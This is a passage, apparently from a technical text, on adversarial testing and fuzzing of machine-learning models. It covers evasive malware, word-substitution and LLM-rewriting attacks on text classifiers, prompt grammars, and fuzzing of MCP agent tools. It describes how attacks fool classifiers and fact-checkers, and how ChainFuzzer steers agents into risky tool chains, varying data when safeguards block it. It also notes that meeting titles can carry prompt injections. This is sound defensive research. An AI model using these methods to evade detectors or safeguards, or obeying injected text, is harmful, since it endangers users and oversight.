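The difference between features and real objects is greatest for programs, because a small edit can stop a program from running. TabularBench includes a malware task with 24,222 features, drawn from Windows programs, and only seven rules. CAA reduced the accuracy of each of the five models by no more than two percentage points. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, MoEvA2 succeeded on 39.3% of records from a similar collection when the target was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The neural networks may be more robust, or the search may have been too short for so many features, as it was for RLN on the botnet data. Both attacks produced only feature vectors, and seven rules are far too few to guarantee that a program with those features exists.

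Pierazzi and colleagues, whose four constraints on real objects apply here, went further and produced working apps. Using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, they automatically created thousands of altered malicious apps that evaded both a well-known detector and a version hardened against attack. Each app took a few minutes on average. This is stronger evidence than a success rate for feature vectors, because nobody has to assume that a program matching the altered vector exists.

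Models that read source code are easier to test with real objects, since a tester can rewrite a program and run both versions. The rewrite must preserve the program's behaviour, and this can be harder than it looks. Here is a short Python program that adds up a list of prices:

```
total = 0
for p in prices:
    total = total + p
```

A tester might replace the `for` loop with a `while` loop and shorten a name:

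```
t = 0
i = 0
while i < len(prices):
    t = t + prices[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Both versions calculate the same sum if `prices` is a list. If it is a generator, which produces its values one at a time and has no length, the second version fails. Later code that uses `total` would also fail unless the tester renamed the variable there too. Running both versions on the same inputs catches many such mistakes.

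Asgari and colleagues' review covers tests of this kind. A changed answer isn't always a failure, even when the rewrite preserves the program's behaviour. If the task is to suggest a name for the function, changing `total` to `t` removes a clue that a human programmer would also use, so a worse suggestion is reasonable.

Results that show little change in a model's accuracy need the same care. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 programs correctly before a rewrite and 795 afterwards. Its accuracy has fallen by only half a percentage point, but 75 answers could have changed, 40 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. A tester who wants to know whether the rewrite affects the model should count the changed answers, not just compare the two totals.

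Even if hardly any answers change, the test may have used the wrong rewrites. A model that ignores variable names will pass every renaming test but could still depend heavily on the type of loop. Random rewrites show how well the model handles ordinary variation in style, much as random noise did for the network detectors. To find out whether an attacker could fool the model, the tester has to search for the rewrites that affect it most, and a short search may miss them.

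## Natural-language inputs and prompts

A tester who rewrites a program can run both versions and compare the results. An English sentence can't be run, so the tester needs another way to check whether an altered sentence is still acceptable English with the same meaning.

A grammar isn't enough for either purpose. Linguists have written large grammars of English, but none accepts exactly the sentences that speakers accept, and speakers disagree about many cases. A sentence can also be grammatical and meaningless, like Noam Chomsky's example from the 1950s, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Readers make mistakes too, and "More people have been to Berlin than I have" sounds fine to many of them at first, although it has no sensible meaning. Even a perfect grammar would only define which strings are English. To check that meaning is preserved, the tester has to compare two strings.

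### Four constraints on altered text

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define a successful attack as a change that fools the model and also satisfies a set of constraints. If F is the model, x the original text and x′ the altered one, the attack succeeds when

G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every constraint i,

where G tests whether x′ fooled the model. They group the constraints into four kinds, and illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

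| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | The text doesn't look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

The attacker's goal determines which of these apply. A disguised plagiarised essay has to stay grammatical, but people who knowingly download an illegally copied PDF won't mind if it looks altered.

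Changing a text can preserve its meaning and still alter the right answer, as renaming variables in code can. For example, if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer.

### Checking the constraints with software

An attack may try thousands of altered sentences, so software has to do most of the checking. It can easily measure overlap by counting changed characters, but it has to approximate the other three constraints.

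For meaning, attacks often use sentence embeddings. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector, and its training puts sentences with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. An attack accepts a change if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. But "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors may be close even though the sentences have opposite meanings.

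Morris and colleagues recommend checking grammar with a rule-based tool such as LanguageTool, which has thousands of hand-written rules for English. It reliably catches errors like "a grates", but it misses errors that no rule covers.

For fluency, a tester can use the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens. Perplexity is the inverse of the text's probability, averaged (geometrically) over its n tokens:

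perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/n).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Please book a room" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If we replace "room" with "chamber", and the model gives that token a probability of 1/2048, the perplexity rises to 16, even though the new sentence is just as grammatical and means nearly the same thing.

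*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that probability is a poor test of grammar because it depends on how likely a sentence's message is as well as on its form. A garbled sentence about something ordinary can be more probable than a correct one about something strange. Probability is a better guide when comparing a minimal pair, such as the same sentence with "compare" and with "compares". The rise in perplexity after a change is therefore more useful to a tester than the perplexity alone, though it can also mislead. A model's internal activations may be a better guide. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on those activations separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probabilities did.

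### What people made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. The classifiers in the human study labeled film and business reviews as positive or negative. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier and asked ten online workers about each.

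The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which seems right for the new text.

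Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so earlier studies that asked about similarity probably got ratings that were too high. Even with the better question, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five ratings.

In a separate test with short film reviews, workers thought a computer had altered 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the genuine ones. LanguageTool found more errors after the attack than before in half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of GeneticAttack's.

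Morris and colleagues then used further ratings to set stricter thresholds. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, where TextFooler had required 0.5, and at least 0.98 between the sentences. They also rejected any change that added an error according to LanguageTool. With the same search method, TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points:

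| Task | Original thresholds | Stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same task on more varied text (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on all three sets of reviews. Some of the remaining examples are convincing. One review advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made the classifier label it positive.

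The threshold for individual words made the most difference. Removing it raised success rates back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised them by less than two percentage points. Most of the original attack's success therefore came from replacing words with others that weren't really synonyms. The stricter thresholds must also have rejected some harmless changes, so the low rates don't show how many valid adversarial examples exist.

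Loose checks can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler's developers reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict checks to both search methods on short film reviews, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%), though it needed more than 160 times as many queries.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) also found the problem to be widespread. They showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. People gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered reviews. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, little better than chance. LanguageTool was again an imperfect substitute for people, finding errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported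 them in about 40%.

The number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people kept the original label. In CaFA's phishing test, changing only a few features seemed a reasonable substitute for knowing the rules. Relying on small changes is less safe for text, where adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

### Text written by language models

An attacker can ask a language model to rewrite the whole text instead of swapping individual words. This solves most of the fluency problem, but it makes changes of meaning harder to detect because so much of the wording differs.

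Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, had GPT-4o rewrite political claims in order to test automated fact-checkers. A rewrite counted only if it passed four checks:

1. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two claims was at least 0.61.
2. Their BERTScore, which compares the two texts word by word using embeddings, was at least 0.77.
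3. GPT-4o judged that the core assertion was the same.
4. GPT-4o-mini judged that the text was grammatical and natural.

The first threshold can't be compared with the stricter-looking 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose, because the two come from different embedding models. Bethany and colleagues set theirs using three people's judgments of 200 pairs of claims. The judges agreed perfectly about coherence but less about meaning, where their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

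GPT-4o's rewrites fooled three fact-checkers built on language models between 20% and 40% of the time. Older attacks that change words or characters succeeded at most 3.9% of the time under the same checks, though they had to be tuned on a substitute model, while GPT-4o's rewrites were sent to the real systems. The successful rewrites had average perplexities of 73 to 111, compared with 207 for the original claims, so a filter that rejected high-perplexity text would have rejected the human-written claims first.

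It's less certain that the claims kept their meaning, because people judged only the pairs used to set the thresholds, not the attack's output. The successful rewrites also used more hedging words, such as "reportedly". Bethany and colleagues regard this as a change of style, but "the office is reportedly closed" can be true when "the office is closed" is false.

A search makes this problem worse because it tends to find the easiest way to pass the check, as FANDANGO did with its one-row CSV files. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score how similar each rewrite was to the original. When they read one method's results, they found that many were just fragments of the original message, even though Llama-3-70B had given them high scores. Other rewrites made hostile comments less hostile, and rewritten spam often had placeholders instead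 of links. A classifier may be right to change its answer when a comment has been toned down.

Sultana and colleagues found that a perplexity filter set to reject 1% of genuine messages missed between 77% and 100% of these rewrites, depending on the task, the model and the attack.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) describes a better check, because people read the rewrites. Six language models rewrote 16,000 human-written texts to test detectors of machine-written text. Three people read 300 of the rewrites and found at least 92% fluent and on topic, with a kappa of 0.71. However, "on topic" is a weaker requirement than "same meaning", since a text that moves a meeting from Monday to Tuesday is still on topic. The poor rewrites, up to 8% of those read, could also be a larger share of the rewrites that fooled a detector. The least successful rewriting method fooled a detector 42.3% of the time.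 If 8% of its rewrites were poor and all of those fooled the detector, they would make up 19% of its successes.

Word replacement is still in use. With GPT-4o as the judge, *LBA* (2026) reports a fluency rate of 38% for its altered film reviews, the best of the five methods compared. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to propose replacements, which cut accuracy to about 2% for classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They measured embedding similarity and the share of tokens changed, but didn't check grammar. In one of their examples, replacing a full stop with the letter "g" changed the classifier's answer. A person would read past the typo, so the classifier made a real error, but a spelling corrector in front of the model might remove the typo.

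### A grammar for prompts

The input to a general-purpose language model is a prompt, which often has distinct parts, such as an instruction, some examples and the text to work on. A grammar can describe how these parts fit together, but not all the English that might go into them.

Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025), in *Diverse Prompts*, wrote such a grammar. With more descriptive names for the placeholders, it looks like this:

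```
<prompt>   ::= <task><steps><entry><reply>
             | <task><entry><reply>
             | <role><task><steps><entry><reply>
             | <role><task><entry><reply>
<task>     ::= <request><examples> | <request>
<examples> ::= Consider this example: EXAMPLE
             | Consider these examples: EXAMPLE <more>
<more>     ::= EXAMPLE | EXAMPLE <more>
<role>     ::= ROLE-1 | ROLE-2 | ... | ROLE-10
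<steps>    ::= STEPS-1 | STEPS-2 | ... | STEPS-10
<request>  ::= REQUEST
<entry>    ::= ENTRY
<reply>    ::= REPLY-FORMAT
```

The words in capitals are slots. Roles and step instructions come from fixed lists, and the other slots take text from the task. The role and the step instruction can each be absent or take one of ten forms, so for any given number of examples, there are 11 × 11 = 121 prompts for each question.

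Santos and colleagues store each prompt as a list of the rules that produced it, numbering the alternatives from zero. One of their lists, filled in here with text for a task about sums, gives:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| prompt 2 | A role, task, step instruction, entry and reply format, in that order |
| role 6 | "You are a patient arithmetic teacher." |
| task 0 | A request followed by examples |
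| request 0 | "Decide whether the sum is correct." |
| examples 0 | "Consider this example: 2+2=4. Yes." |
| steps 3 | "Think in four steps." |
| entry 0 | "3+45=48" |
| reply 0 | "Answer only yes or no." |

To explore these structures, they used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for good solutions of many different kinds. It divides the possible prompts into cells according to features such as the number of examples and the number of reasoning steps, and keeps the best prompt it has found for each cell:

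1. Generate 50 prompts at random from the grammar.
2. Try each prompt on 50 questions. Its fitness is the share that the model answers correctly.
3. Put the prompt in the cell that matches its features if the cell is empty or the prompt beats the current occupant.
4. Mutate some of the prompts, for example by adding an example or changing the role, bring in prompts from the archive of cells, and return to step 2. The search runs for ten rounds.

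This is close to the coverage-guided loop in fuzzing, except that it covers features of the input instead of code. The search here favours prompts that work well, but a tester could reverse the fitness function and search each cell for the prompt that makes the model fail most often.

Santos and colleagues ran the search on seven reasoning tasks with four small models. In 21 of the 28 runs, the search filled more than 60% of the cells with prompts that scored above 55%, while random generation did so in only six. Differences in individual runs were often too small to be conclusive, and they were statistically significant on only two of the tasks.

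The 55% threshold is also low. Six of the tasks have two possible answers, and guessing would score above 55% on 50 such questions about a quarter of the time. Because MAP-Elites keeps the best of several attempts in each cell, many cells could have passed the threshold by luck. On the one task with three answers, only 20% of the cells contained a prompt above 55%, whichever method generated it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the search finds varied prompts than that it finds good ones.

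Different prompt structures worked for different tasks. Examples seemed to help with resolving pronouns, but nearly all the high-scoring prompts on the three-answer logical deduction task had no examples. Asking for more reasoning steps made little difference, but Santos and colleagues limited the models to three tokens of output, which left no room to write the steps out.

The grammar guarantees that every prompt contains a request, a question and a reply format in a sensible order, but it guarantees nothing about the text in the slots. If the example were "2+2=5. Yes.", the prompt would still follow every rule.

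### Tests derived from a prompt's own rules

Many developers have a prompt that their software reuses with different inputs, and they need test inputs for it. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux et al., 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from the prompt and then writes tests for each rule.

One of their prompts takes a sentence and a word from it, and asks for the word's part of speech. The model should return only a short tag from a list, or "Unknown" if no tag fits. PromptPex handles it as follows:

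1. It extracts an input specification: a natural-language sentence, together with a single word from that sentence.
2. It extracts output rules that someone could check without seeing the input, such as "return only the tag, with no other text".
3. It writes an inverse of each rule, such as "return the tag together with its full name".
4. For each rule and each inverse, it writes inputs that meet the input specification. One inverse rule led to a test on the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb and might tempt a model into giving two tags.
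5. It runs the tests on the models that the developer is considering, and another language model judges whether each output complies with the prompt.

GPT-3.5, for example, often wrote "Output:" before the tag, which breaks the rule in step 2.

Sharma and colleagues tested 22 prompts on four models. On all four, PromptPex's tests produced more rule-breaking outputs than tests generated by GPT-5 with careful instructions but no extracted rules. Inverse rules produced more failures than the original rules, and the difference was largest on gpt-oss, the strongest model. The researchers ran each test once per model, so some individual failures may have been due to chance.

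This method gives the developer a kind of rule coverage, since every extracted rule has tests and every test belongs to a rule. Like a count of grammar rules, it doesn't cover combinations of rules. It also depends on extracting the right rules. The judge found that, on average, 89% of the rules had a basis in the prompt. The others can be useful because they often reveal a gap in the prompt. For example, a prompt for sorting news articles didn't specify how to handle an article that fits two categories, so the model made up a rule.

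To check that the rules were complete, Sharma and colleagues built a second prompt from the extracted rules and a description of the task, then compared how often it and the original prompt produced rule-breaking outputs. The cosine similarity of the failure rates was 96.8%, but lists of positive numbers usually have high cosine similarity, even when individual values differ substantially. For example, failure rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% have a similarity of about 97% to rates of 20, 20, 30 and 30%, although the first rate has doubled.

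The main limitation is that the judge checks compliance, not correctness. It isn't given the input, so it would accept a noun tag for "carefully". The input specification is also open to interpretation. Sharma and colleagues counted the invented word "shenative" as a valid input but "12", from the comparison tests, as outside the specification.

PromptPex also reports on a more traditional approach, in which ordinary software generated random inputs from the specification and checked the outputs. This removed the need for a model judge, but it failed on open-ended tasks. If a prompt asks for a clearer version of a paragraph, a program can check whether the new version keeps the names but not whether it keeps the meaning. The random inputs were also mostly typical ones, while PromptPex's own tests targeted borderline cases.

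Most prompt fuzzers, and some languages for composing prompts from reusable parts, are built to test a model's safeguards. In 2025, researchers found that defences that had done well against fixed sets of prompts often failed against a search that adapted to the defences.

### Choosing between a grammar and free rewriting

A grammar is better than free rewriting when the tester wants to know what caused a failure. The tester can rebuild the same structure from the stored list of rules and change one choice while keeping the rest. If, over repeated runs, a model gets `3+45=48` wrong with the teacher role and right without it, the role is probably responsible. The tester can also shrink a failing prompt by removing optional parts, much as Nautilus shrinks a script. Free rewriting changes many things at once. The successful rewrites of political claims were 28% to 54% longer than the originals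 and differed in vocabulary and sentence structure, so it's hard to know which change mattered. The same instruction may also produce different rewrites on another day, so the tester has to save each rewrite.

But a grammar produces only the wording that someone put into it. Ten roles and ten step instructions are a tiny sample of what users might write, so a model could handle all of them well and still fail on an ordinary request worded differently. Free rewriting covers far more of this variety, and the fact-checking results suggest that it finds failures word replacement misses.

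Testers can also use a language model to turn a sum from the calculator's grammar, such as `3+45`, into a short story problem. The tester then has natural wording and a known correct answer, and can automatically reject any story that leaves out one of the numbers. That check would still pass a story in which Ana has 45 apples and gives away 3, which calls for subtraction instead of addition. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the stories, preferably ones that the model being tested got wrong.

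## Tool calls and protocol messages in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as search files or book meetings. Each call has to follow a fixed format, and software rejects calls that don't. This check is similar to the calculator's parser. Fuzzing methods therefore fit tools more directly than they fit the model itself, since software can't reliably check what an English sentence means.

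### How an agent calls a tool

A tool call usually works as follows:

1. The application gives the model the user's request, along with the name, description and schema of each available tool.
2. The model writes a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. The software around the model, often called the orchestrator, passes the call to the tool. Either the orchestrator or the tool's own software checks the arguments against the schema.
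4. The tool runs and its result goes back to the model, which can then answer the user or call another tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that contains the model connects to the server through a client.

The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. If a request is malformed or names an unknown tool, the server returns a protocol error, which may never reach the model. If an argument is wrong, such as a date out of range, the server returns the error as the tool's result, so the model can correct the call and retry.

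The proposal behind this rule, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, uses the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. A schema can check a date's format but not whether the date is in the future. The code editor Cursor often sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same call three times, because the reason for the failure never reached the model.

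Some companies prevent schema errors as the model generates a tool call. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that a model without constraints can write broken JSON, leave out required fields or use the wrong types. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that uses grammar-constrained decoding to make every call match its schema. A server still needs its own checks because other programs can call it. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

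### A calendar tool

Here is a schema for a tool that adds a meeting to a calendar:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "title": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 80},
    "start": {"type": "string",
              "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d\\d-\\d\\dT\\d\\d:\\d\\d$"},
    "end":   {"type": "string",
              "pattern": "^\\d{4}-\\d\\d-\\d\\dT\\d\\d:\\d\\d$"},
    "attendees": {"type": "array", "maxItems": 20,
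                  "items": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "required": ["title", "start", "end", "attendees"]
}
```

The pattern requires times to look like `2026-12-14T10:00`. Three possible messages are:

| Field | Fails the schema | Passes, but ends before it starts | Fully valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| title | Budget review | Budget review | Budget review |
| start | Monday at ten | 2026-12-14T10:00 | 2026-12-14T10:00 |
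| end | 2026-12-14T11:00 | 2026-12-14T09:00 | 2026-12-14T11:00 |
| attendees | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |

The schema check rejects the message with "Monday at ten" because that text doesn't match the pattern. It accepts the meeting that ends at nine because JSON Schema, the language in which MCP tools describe their inputs, can't compare two fields. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 version of MCP allows more of JSON Schema than before, including conditional rules. A schema can now require a link for online meetings, but it still can't require a meeting to end after it starts.

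The calendar's own code has to enforce that rule, just as the calculator's semantic checks catch a name with no value. It also has to reject 30 February, which matches the pattern but isn't a real date. Neither check would catch a valid date that isn't the one the user asked for.

### Generating calls that stay valid

A generator can vary the title's wording and length, the start time, the duration, and the number of attendees. It should calculate the end time from the start time and duration, much as it would calculate a checksum from the data it covers. If it picked the start and end times at random from the same year, about half the meetings would end before they started, and the rest would last four months on average.

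Some valid calls are more likely than others to expose a bug, such as those with a title of exactly 80 characters, no attendees, or a meeting that runs past midnight on New Year's Eve.

In a sequence of calls, some values must come from earlier calls, much as a variable must be declared before it is used. The July 2026 version of MCP no longer keeps a session between calls. If a server needs to remember something, a tool returns an identifier, such as `evt_42`, and the model passes it to the next call. Any string might satisfy the schema of a tool that cancels meetings, but only an identifier from an earlier call refers to a real meeting. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites RESTler, an older fuzzer for web services that handles this problem by working out which calls produce the values that other calls need.

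A generator also inherits any mistakes in the schema. *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (2026) reports that the fuzzer EvoMaster didn't use the examples that developers can include in web service schemas, even after the researchers added support for them. The schemas were syntactically correct but invalid, with problems such as an entry in the wrong place. The researchers had first suspected a bug in their own code.

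### Protocol rules that software kits don't enforce

Many MCP servers rely on official software development kits (SDKs) to read and check messages. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that its main SDKs were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. A check missing from one SDK can therefore be missing from many servers.

MCPGuard looks for such omissions by comparing each constraint in the protocol's machine-readable message schema with the checks in the SDK. If a check seems to be missing, MCPGuard creates a message that breaks the constraint and tests whether the SDK accepts it. For example, one field must be between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001.

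Other rules appear only in the specification's prose. One forbids a server from asking for user input in a form the client hasn't declared support for. Whether a message breaks this rule depends on earlier messages, so the message's schema can't express it. For these rules, MCPGuard finds the relevant functions and asks a language model three times whether a check is missing. It then examines more of the code and, where possible, runs a test.

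Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Seven rules were missing from both, so the 32 gaps concern 25 different rules. Of the 27 gaps found through the machine-readable schema, 21 involved formats, mostly web addresses that an SDK treated as ordinary text. The direct comparison was much more reliable than the language model, with 27 of its 44 suspected gaps confirmed, compared with five of the model's 39.

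Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite. But the suite mostly sends correct messages, so, like a fuzzer that only generates grammatical inputs, it can miss bugs in how the SDKs handle incorrect ones.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the gaps affect real servers by sending malformed web addresses to 32 public ones. All 32 accepted the addresses in two descriptive fields, which may do no harm. When the researchers used a malformed address to request a resource, the servers' own code often caught what the SDK had missed. Of the 21 servers that supported such requests, 15 rejected the address, five looked for the resource and didn't find it, and one accepted the address.

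All these failures were in ordinary code and could occur without an agent making a choice. Sun and colleagues tested SDKs against the November 2025 version of the protocol, so developers may have closed some of the gaps since.

Bugs in the servers themselves can be harder to notice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) classifies 833 reported faults. About 18% involved data and schemas, including values that satisfied a schema but broke the code that used them. In one case, a text field contained a null value, which the interface allowed but later code didn't expect. Some servers did the wrong thing and then reported success in a well-formed message.

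### Tools that don't keep their promises

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) looks for silent failures at the boundary between the model, the orchestrator and the tool. The orchestrator may confirm that a call has the right form, but the arguments can still be unsafe because a web page or another tool's output may have influenced what the model wrote. *ToFu* therefore treats every argument as untrusted, even if it satisfies the schema.

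Suppose the calendar has an export tool whose description promises to save files only in the calendar's folder. The schema says merely that the file name is a string. ToFu would test the tool in three steps:

1. A language model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a collection of 74, in this case one for file locations.
2. The language model writes some starting inputs, and a coverage-guided fuzzer mutates them. The fuzzer changes only the arguments, so each call still fits the schema.
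3. ToFu records which files the tool opens. If one is outside the folder, the test has found a failure, even if the tool reports success.

When ToFu can't observe a tool's inner workings, it checks whether the tool accepted an input that it should have rejected according to its description. Fixed code determines whether a test has failed, both for these tools and for those ToFu can observe, though the language model's choice of checks still affects the result.

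Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 MCP servers and got 508 reports. They removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates by hand, leaving 253 bugs in 118 servers. In 64 of the bugs, a tool could reach files outside its permitted area. The largest group, 115 bugs, came from tools returning text from their input without making it safe for other programs. These bugs matter only if another program interprets that text.

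Choosing the right checks for each tool was important, because when the researchers ran all 74 on every tool, more than 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

ToFu also had trouble getting past early checks, as fuzzers usually do. It reported nothing on some servers that other methods had flagged. In about 63% of those cases, the server failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before reaching its main code. Four servers interfered with the test machine, and one of them deleted files outside its workspace, so testers should isolate any tool they fuzz.

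The 253 bugs were all in ordinary code. The arguments came from ToFu, not from a model, so the results don't measure how often a model would send them.

### Failures that need several tools

Sometimes tools produce a wrong result together even though each one works correctly and follows its schema. Suppose someone names a meeting `=1+1`. The calendar stores the title as text, and an export tool copies it unchanged into a CSV file. A spreadsheet program may then display it as 2, because it treats text that begins with an equals sign as a formula.

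Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, look for more serious cases, in which data passes through one or more tools to an operation such as running code or querying a database. They tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools between them:

1. ChainFuzzer analyses the tools' code to find those whose inputs can affect a risky operation. There were 199.
2. It works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would need, which left 2,388 chains.
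3. It writes a prompt for each chain, runs the agent and compares the calls with the intended sequence. It then revises the prompt until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
4. It adds test data and checks whether the data affects the risky operation. ChainFuzzer also varies the data if the model's safeguards block it.

The third step is necessary because an agent's choices vary between runs. In a sample of 200 chains, agents completed the intended sequence in 27% of runs with the first prompt and 95% with the revised one.

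Wu and colleagues found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. However, 225 of the 365 relied on a malicious user rather than on outside content such as a web page. Such vulnerabilities are serious in a shared online service but often minor in an agent that runs only on the user's own computer.

The underlying weakness was in ordinary code, which let data from one tool reach a risky operation in another without an adequate check. The model also contributed, since it chose the tools and often passed the data between them. The researchers designed the prompts to make the model follow these chains, so their results don't show how often it would follow them in normal use.

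### Changing what the model reads

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters the information that the model receives, without changing the tools' code. It changes the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the information carried over from earlier, or the tools' descriptions and schemas. In each of these four places, it can remove something, add something irrelevant or make something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of change. For example, one edit removed `list` from the actions that a calendar tool's schema allowed. A separate language model checks that the goal is the same and that the agent can still achieve it, even if the agent must first ask the user for missing information.

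Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once in the original form and once with each kind of change. With the changes, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on professional work in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks involving a range of software applications. Every model did worse on both benchmarks. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47 and Kimi-K3 only from 40 to 39, but these individual figures are much less reliable than the overall decline because each model tried each original task just once.

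For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the researchers compared different changes to the tools:

| Change | Cases | Fall in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 |
| Change a field's allowed values | 6 | 16.7 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 |

The researchers suggest that a false description does more harm because it causes no error message, so the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. This is plausible, but the fall of 21.1 points is a net loss of only four tasks, and each of the other falls is a net loss of one.

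The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and none of the 30 outputs raised the possibility that someone had altered the inputs. Since the researchers read only failed runs, we can't tell how often the model detected a problem and recovered.

The failures here came from the model's choices, but a better model wouldn't necessarily avoid them all. If a tool is wrongly described as unable to open a certain type of file, a person might not try opening one with it either.

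### What a schema can't check

The calendar's schema limits the title to 80 characters but doesn't restrict its content. There are more than 10^158 possible titles even if they use only the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. One valid title is "Budget review (moved to Tuesday)", for a meeting that is still on Monday. The message is well-formed and the calendar stores it correctly, but an assistant that reads the title later may tell the user the wrong day. A title could also contain instructions to the assistant, which would make it a prompt injection. Grammar-constrained decoding doesn't prevent either problem, because it controls the message's form and not the meaning of its text.

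A developer can close this gap by replacing the title with a choice from a fixed list of meeting types, but users then can't name their own meetings. The same gap exists in tool descriptions and in the text that tools return, both of which the model reads. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but this helps only if that person notices the problem.

Testers can still look for such failures with metamorphic tests that compare tool calls. If a user asks an assistant to invite the usual people to a meeting, changing the meeting's title from "Budget review" to "Planning review" shouldn't normally change the attendees. Ordinary software can compare the attendee lists over repeated runs, without a person or another model judging the assistant's prose.

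## How perturbation attacks on continuous inputs differ

Changing one word in a meeting's title can move the meeting to a different day. A digital colour image, by contrast, is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and a slight change to one of them gives another image that looks the same. The standard attacks on image classifiers depend on this property.

### Norm balls and gradient steps

A norm ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of an original input. For an image x with d values between 0 and 1, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the set of allowed perturbations as

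T(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d}.

Here ε is the distance limit and p determines how distance is measured. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single value, and with p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255. If p = ∞ and ε = 8/255, a stored value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

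The fast gradient sign method finds a perturbation in a single step:

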